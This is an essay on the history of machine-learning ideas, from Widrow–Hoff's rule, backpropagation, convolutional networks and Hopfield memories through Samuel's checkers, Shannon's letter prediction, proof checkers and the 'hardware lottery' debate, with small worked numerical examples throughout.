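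In its 1960 report, the group expected networks of Adalines to be no harder to train than single ones. This was badly wrong. The group built a machine in which several Adalines voted. When the majority was wrong, the machine adjusted the units whose weighted sums were closest to zero, because they needed the smallest change to switch their votes. But the voting rule was fixed, and the group never found a way to train two layers at once. Widrow later said, "we would have given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop". The Adalines switched abruptly between −1 and +1, so a tiny change in a weight usually left the output unchanged, and there was no slope to guide training.

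Widrow's group turned to signal processing, where the rule was very successful. Engineers used it in high-speed modems and to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines. Alty and Cheong Took write in *Widrow-Hoff LMS Adaline Demonstrator for Schools and Colleges* that countless systems still depend on it. The rule returned to neural networks when Rumelhart set out to extend it to several layers, and this influence is also documented.

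### Networks with several trained layers

Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, had a way to train several layers by 1965. Each unit took two inputs, *x* and *y*, and computed:

Output = *a* + *bx* + *cy* + *dx*² + *ey*² + *fxy*

Ivakhnenko and Lapa used ordinary regression to choose each unit's six coefficients so that its output was as close as possible to the right answer. Each unit took a pair of inputs, so ten inputs gave 45 candidate units. They tested the candidates on separate data, kept the best ones and used their outputs as inputs to the next layer. They stopped adding layers when results on the separate data stopped improving. In 1971 Ivakhnenko described a network with eight layers.

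A single unit of this kind can solve XOR, since *x* + *y* − 2*xy* is correct for all four combinations of 0 and 1. But a layer never changed once it was finished, even if different outputs from it would have been more useful to later layers. Each unit also had to predict the final answer on its own, so the method could discard units that were useful only in combination.

Layer-by-layer training returned in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used it as the first stage of training deep networks. In that stage, the layers learned the structure of the data without labeled answers. The researchers then adjusted all the layers together. I know of no evidence that they drew on Ivakhnenko's method, and the two methods work differently, so the resemblance looks coincidental. In 2012, AlexNet was trained without the layer-by-layer stage.

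Shun'ichi Amari's approach was closer to the modern one. Amari (1967), in *A Theory of Adaptive Pattern Classifiers*, mainly analysed classifiers with a single trained layer. But Amari (1993), in *Backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent method*, says that an old paper of his had proposed stochastic descent for general multilayer networks. The essential change was to replace the abrupt threshold with a smooth response, so that the slope of the error could be calculated for weights in earlier layers too. A student of Amari's simulated a small network with two trainable layers, but the computers of the time could not run large experiments.

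Rumelhart later accepted that Amari had probably discovered gradient training of multilayer networks first, but said he and his colleagues had not known of any precursors. Their work was therefore an independent rediscovery.

### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation is an efficient way to find the slope for every weight in a network. Mathematicians call the general method reverse-mode differentiation, because it starts from the final result and works backwards. Take a calculation with two steps:

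- Step 1: *h* = *a* × *x*
- Step 2: *y* = *b* × *h*

If *x* is 2 and the weights are *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 3, then *h* is 1 and *y* is 3. Suppose the right answer is 2, and the loss is half the squared error, or 0.5. The slopes are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| *y* | *y* − right answer = 3 − 2 | 1 |
| *b* | slope for *y* × *h* = 1 × 1 | 1 |
| *h* | slope for *y* × *b* = 1 × 3 | 3 |
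| *a* | slope for *h* × *x* = 3 × 2 | 6 |

Raising *a* by a tiny amount would raise the loss by about six times that amount, so *a* should fall. Subtracting a hundredth of each weight's slope gives *a* = 0.44 and *b* = 2.99. The output is then 2.63 and the loss falls to 0.20. In a real network, each unit also passes its output through a smooth curve, and the backward calculation multiplies by that curve's slope.

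The method saves work by using the slopes calculated for one step to calculate those for the step before it. In a network of ten layers with ten units each, 100 million routes lead from each unit in the first layer to each unit in the last, but the backward calculation goes through each of the 900 connections only once. Changing the weights one at a time to measure their effects would take a million extra runs for a network with a million weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains that for calculations built from additions and multiplications, reverse mode needs only about three times as many multiplications as the original calculation, however many weights there are. Its main drawback is that the computer must store the intermediate results or calculate them again.

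### Who added what to backpropagation

| Researchers | Dates | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970 | An efficient method for any calculation made of simple steps |
| Paul Werbos | 1971–1982 | Its use to train models, including multilayer neural networks |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams | 1982–1986 | Experiments in which hidden units learned useful features, and an explanation that made the method widely known |

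Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors for a master's thesis in Helsinki, and the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park. In the example above, the slope of 3 for *h* means that a small rounding error in *h* changes the loss by three times that error. He did not present the method as a way to calculate gradients with little computation, and Griewank reports that it got little response until the late 1980s.

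Other people kept finding the same method. Engineers used related calculations in control theory and chemical engineering in the 1960s. Bert Speelpenning wrote a program that applied reverse mode automatically in 1980, and Griewank rediscovered the method in 1987. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls automatic differentiation "perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature".

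Werbos developed backpropagation at Harvard around 1971, apparently without knowing about Linnainmaa's thesis. He saw that multilayer networks needed smooth units, but his 1974 dissertation applied the method to a forecasting model of nationalism and political assimilation. He published the method's application to neural networks in 1982.

In 1982, Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule, and he said he had no idea that Werbos had worked on it. David Parker also rediscovered it that year. The similarity to Linnainmaa's and Werbos's work therefore comes from independent rediscovery, while the debt to Rosenblatt and Widrow is documented.

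Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed in *Learning Internal Representations* how a hidden unit, one between the inputs and the output, makes XOR solvable. The unit needs to detect when both inputs are on:

| Input A | Input B | Hidden unit | A + B − 2 × hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A person could wire such a unit by hand, but backpropagation can find a solution from examples, which matters far more when nobody knows which hidden units would help.

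Linnainmaa's more general version, which works on almost any calculation, took longer to reach AI. In *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014) complained that machine learning researchers made little use of existing tools for it. Such tools are now a standard part of neural network software. Surveys cite Linnainmaa's thesis as an early description of the method, but few people had read the thesis, and those who rediscovered the method had more influence on the tools.

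### From the neocognitron to AlexNet

Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, published in 1980, recognised handwritten characters even when they were slightly shifted or distorted. Its design came from the biology of the visual cortex. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) recounts that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described simple and complex cells there in 1962. A simple cell responds to a feature, such as a line, in a particular place, while a complex cell still responds if the feature moves slightly.

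Fukushima alternated layers of both types. The first type applies the same small detector at every position, an operation called convolution. For example, a detector with weights −1 and +1 finds the left edge of a bright area:

| Row of pixels | Detector's output at each position | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 |

When the edge moves, the detector's response moves with it, but a unit that takes the largest response has the same output for both rows. This simplifies what the second type of layer does.

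The neocognitron could learn features without labelled examples by strengthening the units that responded most to a pattern. But it could not use errors in its final answer to improve its early detectors.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Its first layer applied 12 detectors of 5×5 pixels at 64 positions each, which required 19,968 connections. Because each detector used the same 25 weights at every position, the layer had only 1,068 numbers to learn, including a separate threshold for each unit. The network misread about 5% of the test digits. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, Bell Labs' digit recognition went into commercial cheque readers in 1996.

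AlexNet used the same basic approach in 2012, with about 60 million weights, 1.2 million training images and two graphics processors. It had other important improvements, but its biggest difference from the 1989 network was its size. The papers document the influence at each step. LeCun's group credited the neocognitron and noted that backpropagation had not been available for it, and the AlexNet paper cited LeCun.

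### Double descent

In the 1980s, NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights, learned to pronounce English text and worked well on new words. Critics had predicted that it would memorise its training data and do badly on new examples, as statisticians had long expected of models with too many parameters.

Double descent is one reason such models can work. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls, then rises, then falls again. In simple models, the error peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of training examples.

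For example, suppose a model has only one input and is trained on one example, in which the input happens to be 0.1 and the right answer is 1. To fit that example exactly, the model's weight must be 10. If a new example has an input of 1 and the right answer is again 1, the model predicts 10.

If the model gets a second input that is 1 in both examples, many pairs of weights fit the training example. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.10 and 0.99, which gives a prediction of 1.09 for the new example. The extra parameter helps because the model no longer needs an extreme weight. The improvement depends on choosing the smallest weights that fit, since other pairs could do much worse.

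Researchers had seen the effect decades before it became famous. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to these studies:

- In 1989 Vallet and colleagues found it in experiments with artificial data, in which they varied the number of training examples.
- In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved for certain very large linear models that performance improves on either side of the peak.
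- In 2000 Robert Duin found it on real data by varying the number of inputs.

Widrow and Hoff's test of ten weights on ten examples was also at the point where the peak can occur. They did not try fewer examples than weights, so they could not have seen the second descent.

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described double descent in 2018 and published their paper the next year. They showed it in small neural networks and in random forests, which combine many decision trees. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues then found it in modern networks trained to translate text and to classify images, some of which were mislabeled.

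Belkin's group probably rediscovered the pattern independently, since, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out, they discussed why it had been absent from earlier research. Loog and colleagues objected to that history but accepted that the new findings went well beyond the old ones.

The early studies mostly concerned simple linear models, and they showed that the peak can be avoided. Vallet's group had already found that regularisation, which discourages a model from using large weights, helps to avoid it. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that some other classifiers may have no peak. Double descent helps to explain why very large networks can work, but developers did not need the theory to build them.

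### Associative memory and attention

In 1972 Amari described an associative memory, a network that could learn patterns and recover a whole pattern from a damaged copy. John Hopfield published a similar network in 1982. To store one pattern of +1s and −1s, the network sets the weight between each pair of units to the product of their values. To recall it, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the sum.

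Suppose the stored pattern is +1, +1, −1, −1, and the second unit has wrongly changed to −1. The other three units have the values +1, −1 and −1, and their weights to the second unit are also +1, −1 and −1. The weighted sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the second unit returns to +1. The other units keep their correct values.

Hopfield added an analogy with physics. He defined an energy for each state of the network and showed that updating units one at a time never increases it, so the network settles into a stable state. Hopfield did not cite Amari's 1972 paper, which suggests that he rediscovered the idea independently, though he may have come across it before.

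Hopfield networks could not store much. With random patterns, recall breaks down at about 0.14 patterns per unit, so a network of 100 units can store about 14. They still influenced neural network research. Hinton learned about them in 1982 and combined them with a method from physics to create the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns probabilities. It proved much slower to train than networks using backpropagation.

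Associative memory returned in work on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others. Attention compares a query with stored items and mixes their contents, giving more weight to closer matches. Suppose two stored patterns match the current one with scores of 3 and 1. A Hopfield network weights them 3 to 1. Basic attention raises *e* to the power of each score, which makes the ratio *e*² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Closer matches stand out more, and a memory that uses this rule can store far more patterns than a Hopfield network.

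In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues, building explicitly on Hopfield's 1982 network, showed that one step of a modernised version is mathematically equivalent to transformer attention. But the transformer had appeared three years earlier, and its designers had taken attention from research on machine translation. The original transformer therefore resembles Hopfield's network but was not derived from it.

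## Early papers on games, language and proof whose ideas returned

Today's language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of a text and from rewards for solving problems. Both ideas date from around 1950, when people did the predicting and very simple machines learned from rewards. Machine-checked proof, which now supplies some of the rewards, dates from the late 1960s.

### Rewards and the credit-assignment problem

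In the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation test, Turing also suggested building a "child machine" and educating it. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat its last action, and a punishment would make it less likely. Turing tried this on a simple machine but did not consider it a real success. He also saw that a pupil with no other guidance cannot receive more information than the rewards and punishments contain. A game that ends in a win or a loss supplies at most one bit, the information in a coin toss, however many moves it took.

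Donald Michie built such a learner from matchboxes and described it in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963). It had 287 boxes, one for each essentially different position that the opening player can face at noughts and crosses. Each box contained beads whose colours stood for the possible moves, and the operator chose a move by drawing a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removed the drawn bead from every box used in the game. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead of the drawn colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three.

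Boxes for early moves started with more beads, so a single game changed them less:

| Box | Chance of the chosen move | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move | 4 of 12 (33%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Seventh move | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Michie assumed that the last moves of a game usually deserve most of the credit or blame for the result. In a computer version, two learners reached near-expert play after a few hundred games against each other. A learner facing random moves never became infallible, probably because the rewards were too strong and it settled on some moves too early. Michie then changed the program to compare each result with the average of past results, so a draw counted as a success for a player that usually lost. Many modern methods make a similar adjustment, though they apparently didn't take it from Michie.

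Checkers and chess have too many positions to give each one its own box, and long games also make it harder to tell which moves deserve credit. In 1961 Marvin Minsky named this second difficulty the credit-assignment problem. If a million decisions go into a win, the program has to work out which of them deserve the credit. One of his examples was a program that tried to learn programming by rewarding individual instructions that had appeared in successful programs. It took about a thousand times as long as random guessing. Minsky thought the credit belonged to groups of instructions that worked together, and recommended breaking hard tasks into smaller goals.

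### From Samuel's checkers to AlphaZero

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that could learn before a game ended. The program scored a position by adding up features such as mobility, each multiplied by a weight. It then corrected that score using one that took several future moves into account, which is usually more reliable. Samuel called the difference between the two scores delta.

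Suppose the program scored its last position at +2, with mobility contributing +3 and control of the centre −1. After the opponent's reply, it looks ahead and gets +6. Delta is +4, so the position was better than it seemed, and mobility should count for more. For each feature, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of its contribution and the sign of delta. At first, each result moved this correlation a sixteenth of the way towards +1 or −1:

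| Feature | Contribution | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | +3 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 16 = 0.4375 |
| Control of the centre | −1 | 0.20 | 0.20 − 1.20 ÷ 16 = 0.125 |

The ratio between the correlations rises from 2 to 3.5. The program rounded the ratio down to a whole number *n* and made one weight 2ⁿ times the other, so mobility's weight rises from 4 times that of centre control to 8 times.

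Samuel also tried plain memorisation. The program saved positions with the scores it had calculated by looking three moves ahead. When a later search reached a saved position, it used the saved score and so in effect looked six moves ahead. With 53,000 saved positions the program played good openings, but Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many to improve its middle game much. Adjusting the weights took far less memory and produced a good middle game but weak openings.

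After 8 to 10 hours of machine time, Samuel's checkers program could play better than he could. In 1967, he described a much improved version in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, but it was still no match for the best players.

One flaw was that delta only compared the program's scores with each other. A program that gave every position the same score would always have a delta of zero, so it would never correct itself even though it was useless. Samuel tried to prevent this by fixing the weight for having more pieces than the opponent, but the other weights could still cancel it out, as Sutton (1988) pointed out in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. This may explain why Samuel's program sometimes got worse as it played itself.

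Sutton fixed the value of final positions, for example at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and turned Samuel's method into a general rule for learning predictions. The simplest version is:

Change in weight = rate × (next prediction − current prediction) × slope of the current prediction

Suppose a program has learned from many games that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. It reaches that position from one it hasn't seen before, but happens to win the game. Learning from the result alone would move the new position's estimated chance of winning towards 100%. Temporal-difference learning would move it towards 10%, which is much closer to the truth. This advantage depends on the later position's estimate being good, since any error in it also affects the earlier position's estimate.

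Other versions also correct earlier predictions, usually by smaller amounts. If a version corrects them all equally, a program that uses weighted sums makes exactly the same changes over a whole game as it would under Widrow and Hoff's 1960 rule. Sutton says the key idea came from Samuel's work on checkers.

Samuel had to supply the features himself, because he had no satisfactory way for the program to invent them. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, used Sutton's method to train a neural network that learned its own features for backgammon. The network started with random weights and played both sides. Its earliest games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made features. Adding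 the hand-made features to the new network made it stronger.

Backgammon suited this approach. Each turn has several hundred combinations of dice and moves, so searching far ahead is impractical and judging positions well matters more. The dice may also have helped by forcing the program to try varied positions.

AlphaZero, described by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), revived Samuel's idea in a different form. Its network estimates the result of the game and gives each move a probability. If the network gives two moves 60% and 40%, but a search gives them 20% and 80%, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's, and the next search starts from better guesses. The estimate of the result, however, is trained on how the game ended, not on a later prediction.

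The AlphaZero paper cites Samuel and Tesauro as forerunners, and David Silver, who led the project, had been Sutton's doctoral student. AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours, a similar time to Samuel's program, but used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games. Samuel's IBM computer took 7.5 milliseconds to score one position. Samuel had expected neural networks to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but he chose hand-made features because the networks of 1959 were far too small.

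### Predicting the next letter

Predictions about a text can be tested at every letter, far more often than rewards arrive. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon wanted to know how much information English carries per letter. The available frequency tables covered at most three letters in a row, and no table could go much further, because 26 letters and a space can form 282 billion sequences of eight characters. Shannon instead used a person as the predictor, because anyone who speaks a language has absorbed a great deal of its statistics.

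Shannon had a subject guess each character of an unfamiliar passage until the guess was right, then move on to the next. In one passage, the first guess was right for 79 of 102 characters. For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the subject use a dictionary and frequency tables. In another test, the subject knew the preceding 100 letters and guessed right the first time in 80 of 100 cases.

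Counting guesses gives only a range for the amount of information. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess always succeeds when the first fails. This result has at least two possible explanations:

- Every letter is a choice between one option with an 80% chance and another with 20%, which gives 0.72 bits per letter.
- 60% of letters are certain and the others are even choices between two options, which gives 0.4 bits per letter.

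Shannon worked out general formulas for these limits and applied them to the experiment:

| Preceding letters known | Bits per letter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 to 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| 14 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 to 1.3 |

Shannon's samples were small, and his upper limit on the entropy of English even rose from 2.2 to 2.8 bits per letter when the subject knew six letters instead of five. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii objected that Shannon used only one subject, and repeated the experiment with many online workers.

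Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets, which also show how confident a person is. The score for each character is −log₂ of the share of money bet on it, so a bet of half the money scores 1 bit and a bet of a quarter scores 2. A language model's loss is the same quantity, with probabilities in place of bets, tokens in place of characters and a different base for the logarithm.

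The idea entered computing through speech recognition. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, led a group at IBM that predicted words from counts of short word sequences. Neural networks later replaced the counts, notably in a 2003 model by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, and OpenAI trained its first GPT model to predict text in 2018. Shannon's influence is therefore documented, but he had used prediction to measure English rather than to teach a machine other skills.

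*Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* reports that a model from 1996 reached 1.22 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range. The Chinchilla team's estimated minimum loss of 1.69 nats per token equals 2.4 bits, or about 0.6 bits per character if a token averages four characters. That matches the bottom of Shannon's range, but the agreement is partly luck because the texts and character sets differ.

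In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor that considers every computer program whose output begins with the data seen so far. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Suppose the data are 010101, and only two programs fit:

| Program | Length | Relative weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 10 bits | 8 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then only 1s | 13 bits | 1 | 1 |

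The next digit is then 0 with probability 8/9. Solomonoff's method can learn any pattern that a computer can produce, but no computer can carry it out exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually produce the right output. Language models also do well by finding regularities that compress text, but they descend from Shannon's line of work, so their connection to Solomonoff is mostly a resemblance.

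### Selective memory and division of labour

In 1964 Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently published kernel regression, which makes a prediction by averaging the answers of stored examples, with more weight on examples whose inputs are closer to the new input. Suppose an input of 1 had the answer 10, and an input of 3 had the answer 20. For a new input of 1.5, a common weighting formula, e^(−distance² ÷ 2), gives the two examples weights of 0.88 and 0.32, so the prediction is 12.7.

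Attention averages information from earlier tokens in much the same way. Each token has a key, a list of numbers, and its weight depends on how closely that key matches the current token's query. If all keys have the same magnitude, the two methods can give identical weights. But a transformer learns what counts as a close match, while kernel regression normally uses a fixed distance, which works badly for long lists of numbers because almost everything is then far from everything else. Researchers pointed out the similarity only after attention was in use, so this is a resemblance rather than a known borrowing.

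Jürgen Schmidhuber's fast weights, from 1991, came closer to one kind of attention. One network learned slowly in the usual way and changed the weights of a second network at every step, so the second network's weights served as a short-term memory. To store a value, the first network multiplied it by a key and added the result to those weights. Suppose it stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 8 under (0, 1). The weights are then (5, 8), and multiplying them by the key (1, 0) gives back 5. If it then stores 10 under (0.6, 0.8), the weights become (11, 16), and the key (1, 0) returns 11 instead of 5.

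In 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber showed that linear attention, a form of attention introduced the year before that takes less computation, is essentially this kind of memory. They also reduced the interference by storing only the error, as Widrow and Hoff's rule does. In the example, the memory already returns 9.4 for the new key, so the rule adds only 0.6 times that key. The weights become (5.36, 8.48), the new key returns 10, and the key (1, 0) returns 5.36.

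Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. A fast-weight memory needs only ten times as much work for the longer text, but its size is fixed, so it can't store everything. Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-Next therefore uses a descendant of the error-storing rule in three quarters of its layers and ordinary attention in the rest. Linear attention seems to have been a rediscovery, since its inventors started from the transformer, but the influence of the earlier fast-weight work on these later models is documented.

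Mixtures of experts divide the work between networks. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several "expert" networks together with a gating network that set each expert's share of the final answer. Suppose the right answer is 10, expert A outputs 9 with a share of 70%, and expert B outputs 13 with a share of 30%. The blend is 10.2, so training on the blend's error alone would treat B's bad answer as a useful correction. Jacobs and colleagues instead multiplied each share by e^(−error² ÷ 2) and assigned credit in proportion to the result, which gives A 99%. A therefore learns most from the example, and the gating network learns to give A a larger share in similar cases.

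These early systems ran every expert, so they saved no computation. In 2017 Noam Shazeer, Hinton and others ran only a few experts for each token, which let them build much larger models with little extra computation. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Hinton co-wrote both the 1991 and 2017 papers, so the influence is easy to document.

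### Finding proofs and checking them

The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed in 1956, searched for proofs by working backwards. To prove that A implies C, for example, it could find a known theorem that A implies B and then try to prove that B implies C. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics.

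Communications of the ACM recounts that Newell and Simon first simulated the program on paper, and that it used rules of thumb to discard unpromising steps. This approach worked startlingly well on textbook logic, but the results were disappointing when Newell and Simon extended it to other problems. The obstacle was the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill later criticised. Narrowing ten choices per step to two would cut the number of possible ten-step proofs from 10 billion to 1,024, but nobody could write rules that good for most of mathematics. Later theorem provers were much more capable, but they used different methods, and their designers didn't claim that they imitated human thought.

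The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn left the search for proofs to people and used the computer to check every step. Automath, the language he began developing for this in 1967, treated a proof that A implies B as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The computer then only had to check that each function received the right kind of input, which it could do without understanding the mathematics. The logician William Howard independently described the same connection between proofs and functions in 1969.

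In the 1970s Bert van Benthem Jutting, one of de Bruijn's students, translated a whole textbook on the foundations of analysis into Automath. Most mathematicians stayed away from Automath because it required them to spell out every step. Its principle survived in Coq, a proof checker whose founders cited Automath, so the influence is documented. Lean uses a logic closely related to Coq's.

Language models can now suggest promising steps in a proof and write out the tedious details. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, applied AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean and learned from those that Lean accepted. Lean can also show which step failed, which is far more informative than a single reward for the whole proof. In 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs checked in Lean.

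A model can find a proof without a proof checker. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's olympiad models of 2025 wrote their solutions in ordinary language, and people graded them. A checker matters more when a proof is too long for anyone to read, as with the 17 million lines of Lean in which Alpöge and Claude first proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone accidentally writes a theorem about numbers that are both even and odd, Lean will accept a trivial proof of almost anything about them, because no such numbers exist.

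## Why early ideas waited for decades

How long an idea waited depends on which events mark the start and end of the wait. Hooker (2020, *The Hardware Lottery*) and Schmidhuber (2022, *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*) both say backpropagation waited about four decades, but they measure different periods. Hooker counts from a 1963 paper to the early 2000s, when researchers began to train networks on graphics processors. Schmidhuber counts from Linnainmaa's 1970 work to about 2010, when most researchers accepted the method for networks with many layers. The wait is only four years if counted from Werbos's 1982 paper on neural networks to 1986, when the method became popular.

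The lack of computing power explains quite well why backpropagation took so long to produce impressive results, but it explains less well why so few people noticed the method at first.

### What faster computers and more data were worth

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun's group had trained to read handwritten digits in 1989. The original images seem to be lost, so he used shrunken digits from MNIST. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days on a Sun workstation for the original. *Deep Neural Nets* describes how he added modern methods to the network one after another.

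| Version | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 |
| + modern loss function | 7,291 | 87 |
| + modern optimiser | 7,291 | 72 |
| + images shifted by up to a pixel, longer training | 7,291 | 43 |
| + dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 32 |
| Copy without the modern methods | 50,000 | 54 |
| Copy with all of them | 50,000 | 24 |

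Modern methods removed about 60% of the errors without a bigger network or more original images. They roughly quadrupled the training time, so LeCun's group would have needed about 12 days of computing instead of three. Some of the ideas were old. Schmidhuber traces rectified units, which output zero for any negative sum, to Fukushima in 1969. He traces an early form of dropout, which switches units off at random during training, to 1990.

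These improvements were possible on slow computers but hard to find. Testing 100 variations at three days each would have taken one workstation ten months, while Karpathy's laptop could test them all in two and a half hours.

Training on more data also required more computing. In the run that used the old methods on 50,000 images, the network processed about 30 times as many examples in total, which would have taken the workstation three months.

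Reading digits was easy enough for a network with fewer than 10,000 weights, but recognising ordinary photographs was far beyond the computers of 1989. Karpathy's figures imply that the workstation did about 250,000 operations a second on the digit network. Training AlexNet required about 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken more than 60,000 years at that speed. A machine 10,000 times as fast would still have needed six years, and nobody had 1.2 million labelled photographs to train the network on.

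### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, drew a general rule from such cases in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs because it helps right away, but general methods that can use growing amounts of computing power eventually overtake those programs, as happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

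Sensible people may have ignored good ideas because those ideas needed years of growth in computing power to match existing methods. Suppose a hand-built program scores 80% and can't improve much, while a learning program scores 60% and gains 5 points whenever computing power doubles. If computing power doubles every 21 months, as training compute did before 2010, the learning program needs seven years to catch up, which is longer than most research grants last.

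The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the winning methods contain a lot of human design. Convolution works because a person decided that a detector should look for the same feature everywhere in an image. Karpathy's results support Brooks on a small scale, since better methods removed more errors than seven times as much data did.

Sutton's rule is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Genetic algorithms, which repeatedly recombine the best of many candidate solutions, fit the rule because they are general and can use as much computing power as is available. Communications of the ACM describes them as a hot area of AI after the expert-systems boom, but they never became the field's main approach.

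Hooker puts more weight on the kind of computer than on its speed. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors handle varied instructions well but lose time moving data to and from memory. Neural networks mostly need many simple multiplications, which graphics processors can do in parallel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. According to Hooker, researchers solved the same task a year later with two cores and four graphics processors.

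Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but continuing to improve them cost too much without a mass market. Video games created a mass market for graphics processors.

Hooker makes a similar argument about software. Lisp and Prolog, the main AI languages until the mid-1990s, suited logic and made neural networks cumbersome to write. This difficulty can't have been decisive, because LeCun's group wrote its 1989 network in Lisp.

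A stronger objection is that hardware is not just luck. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware design, and that the dominant approach in a field shapes the tools people build. If neural networks had been more popular in 1985, more companies might have paid for suitable chips. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

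### What *Perceptrons* proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied perceptrons in which only the last layer is trained and each association unit takes input from a limited part of the picture. The best-known social explanation for the delay is that the book supposedly proved neural networks useless, which is a broader claim than its results support.

One theorem is about parity, which means deciding whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. If the picture has *n* points, at least one unit must look at all of them. XOR is the case with two points. The proof goes roughly like this:

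- Suppose a perceptron gets parity right and no unit looks at more than *k* points. Rearranging the points doesn't change how many are black, so the weighted sum must have the right sign for every rearrangement. The average over all rearrangements must then have the right sign too.
- This average depends only on *m*, the number of black points, and it is a polynomial in *m* of degree *k* or less.
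- The average has to change sign every time *m* rises by one, from 0 to *n*. That makes *n* changes, but a polynomial of degree *k* can change sign at most *k* times. So *k* must be at least *n*.

Rosenblatt's machine had a camera with 400 pixels, so one unit would have had to take input from all 400. That would have defeated the purpose of combining many simple, partial observations.

The theorem does not apply to networks in which several layers learn. Minsky and Papert offered only their intuition that the extension to such networks would be "sterile", and they called for research to check it. Schmidhuber complains that Ivakhnenko and Lapa had trained several layers four years earlier, and that Minsky neither cited them nor corrected the book later.

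In a 1996 sociological study of the controversy, Mikel Olazaran examined how these proofs came to be seen as discrediting the whole approach. He found that researchers had interpreted the proofs differently. He argued that the harshest interpretation became the official one because it justified the growing dominance of symbolic AI, which manipulates coded symbols by logical rules. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

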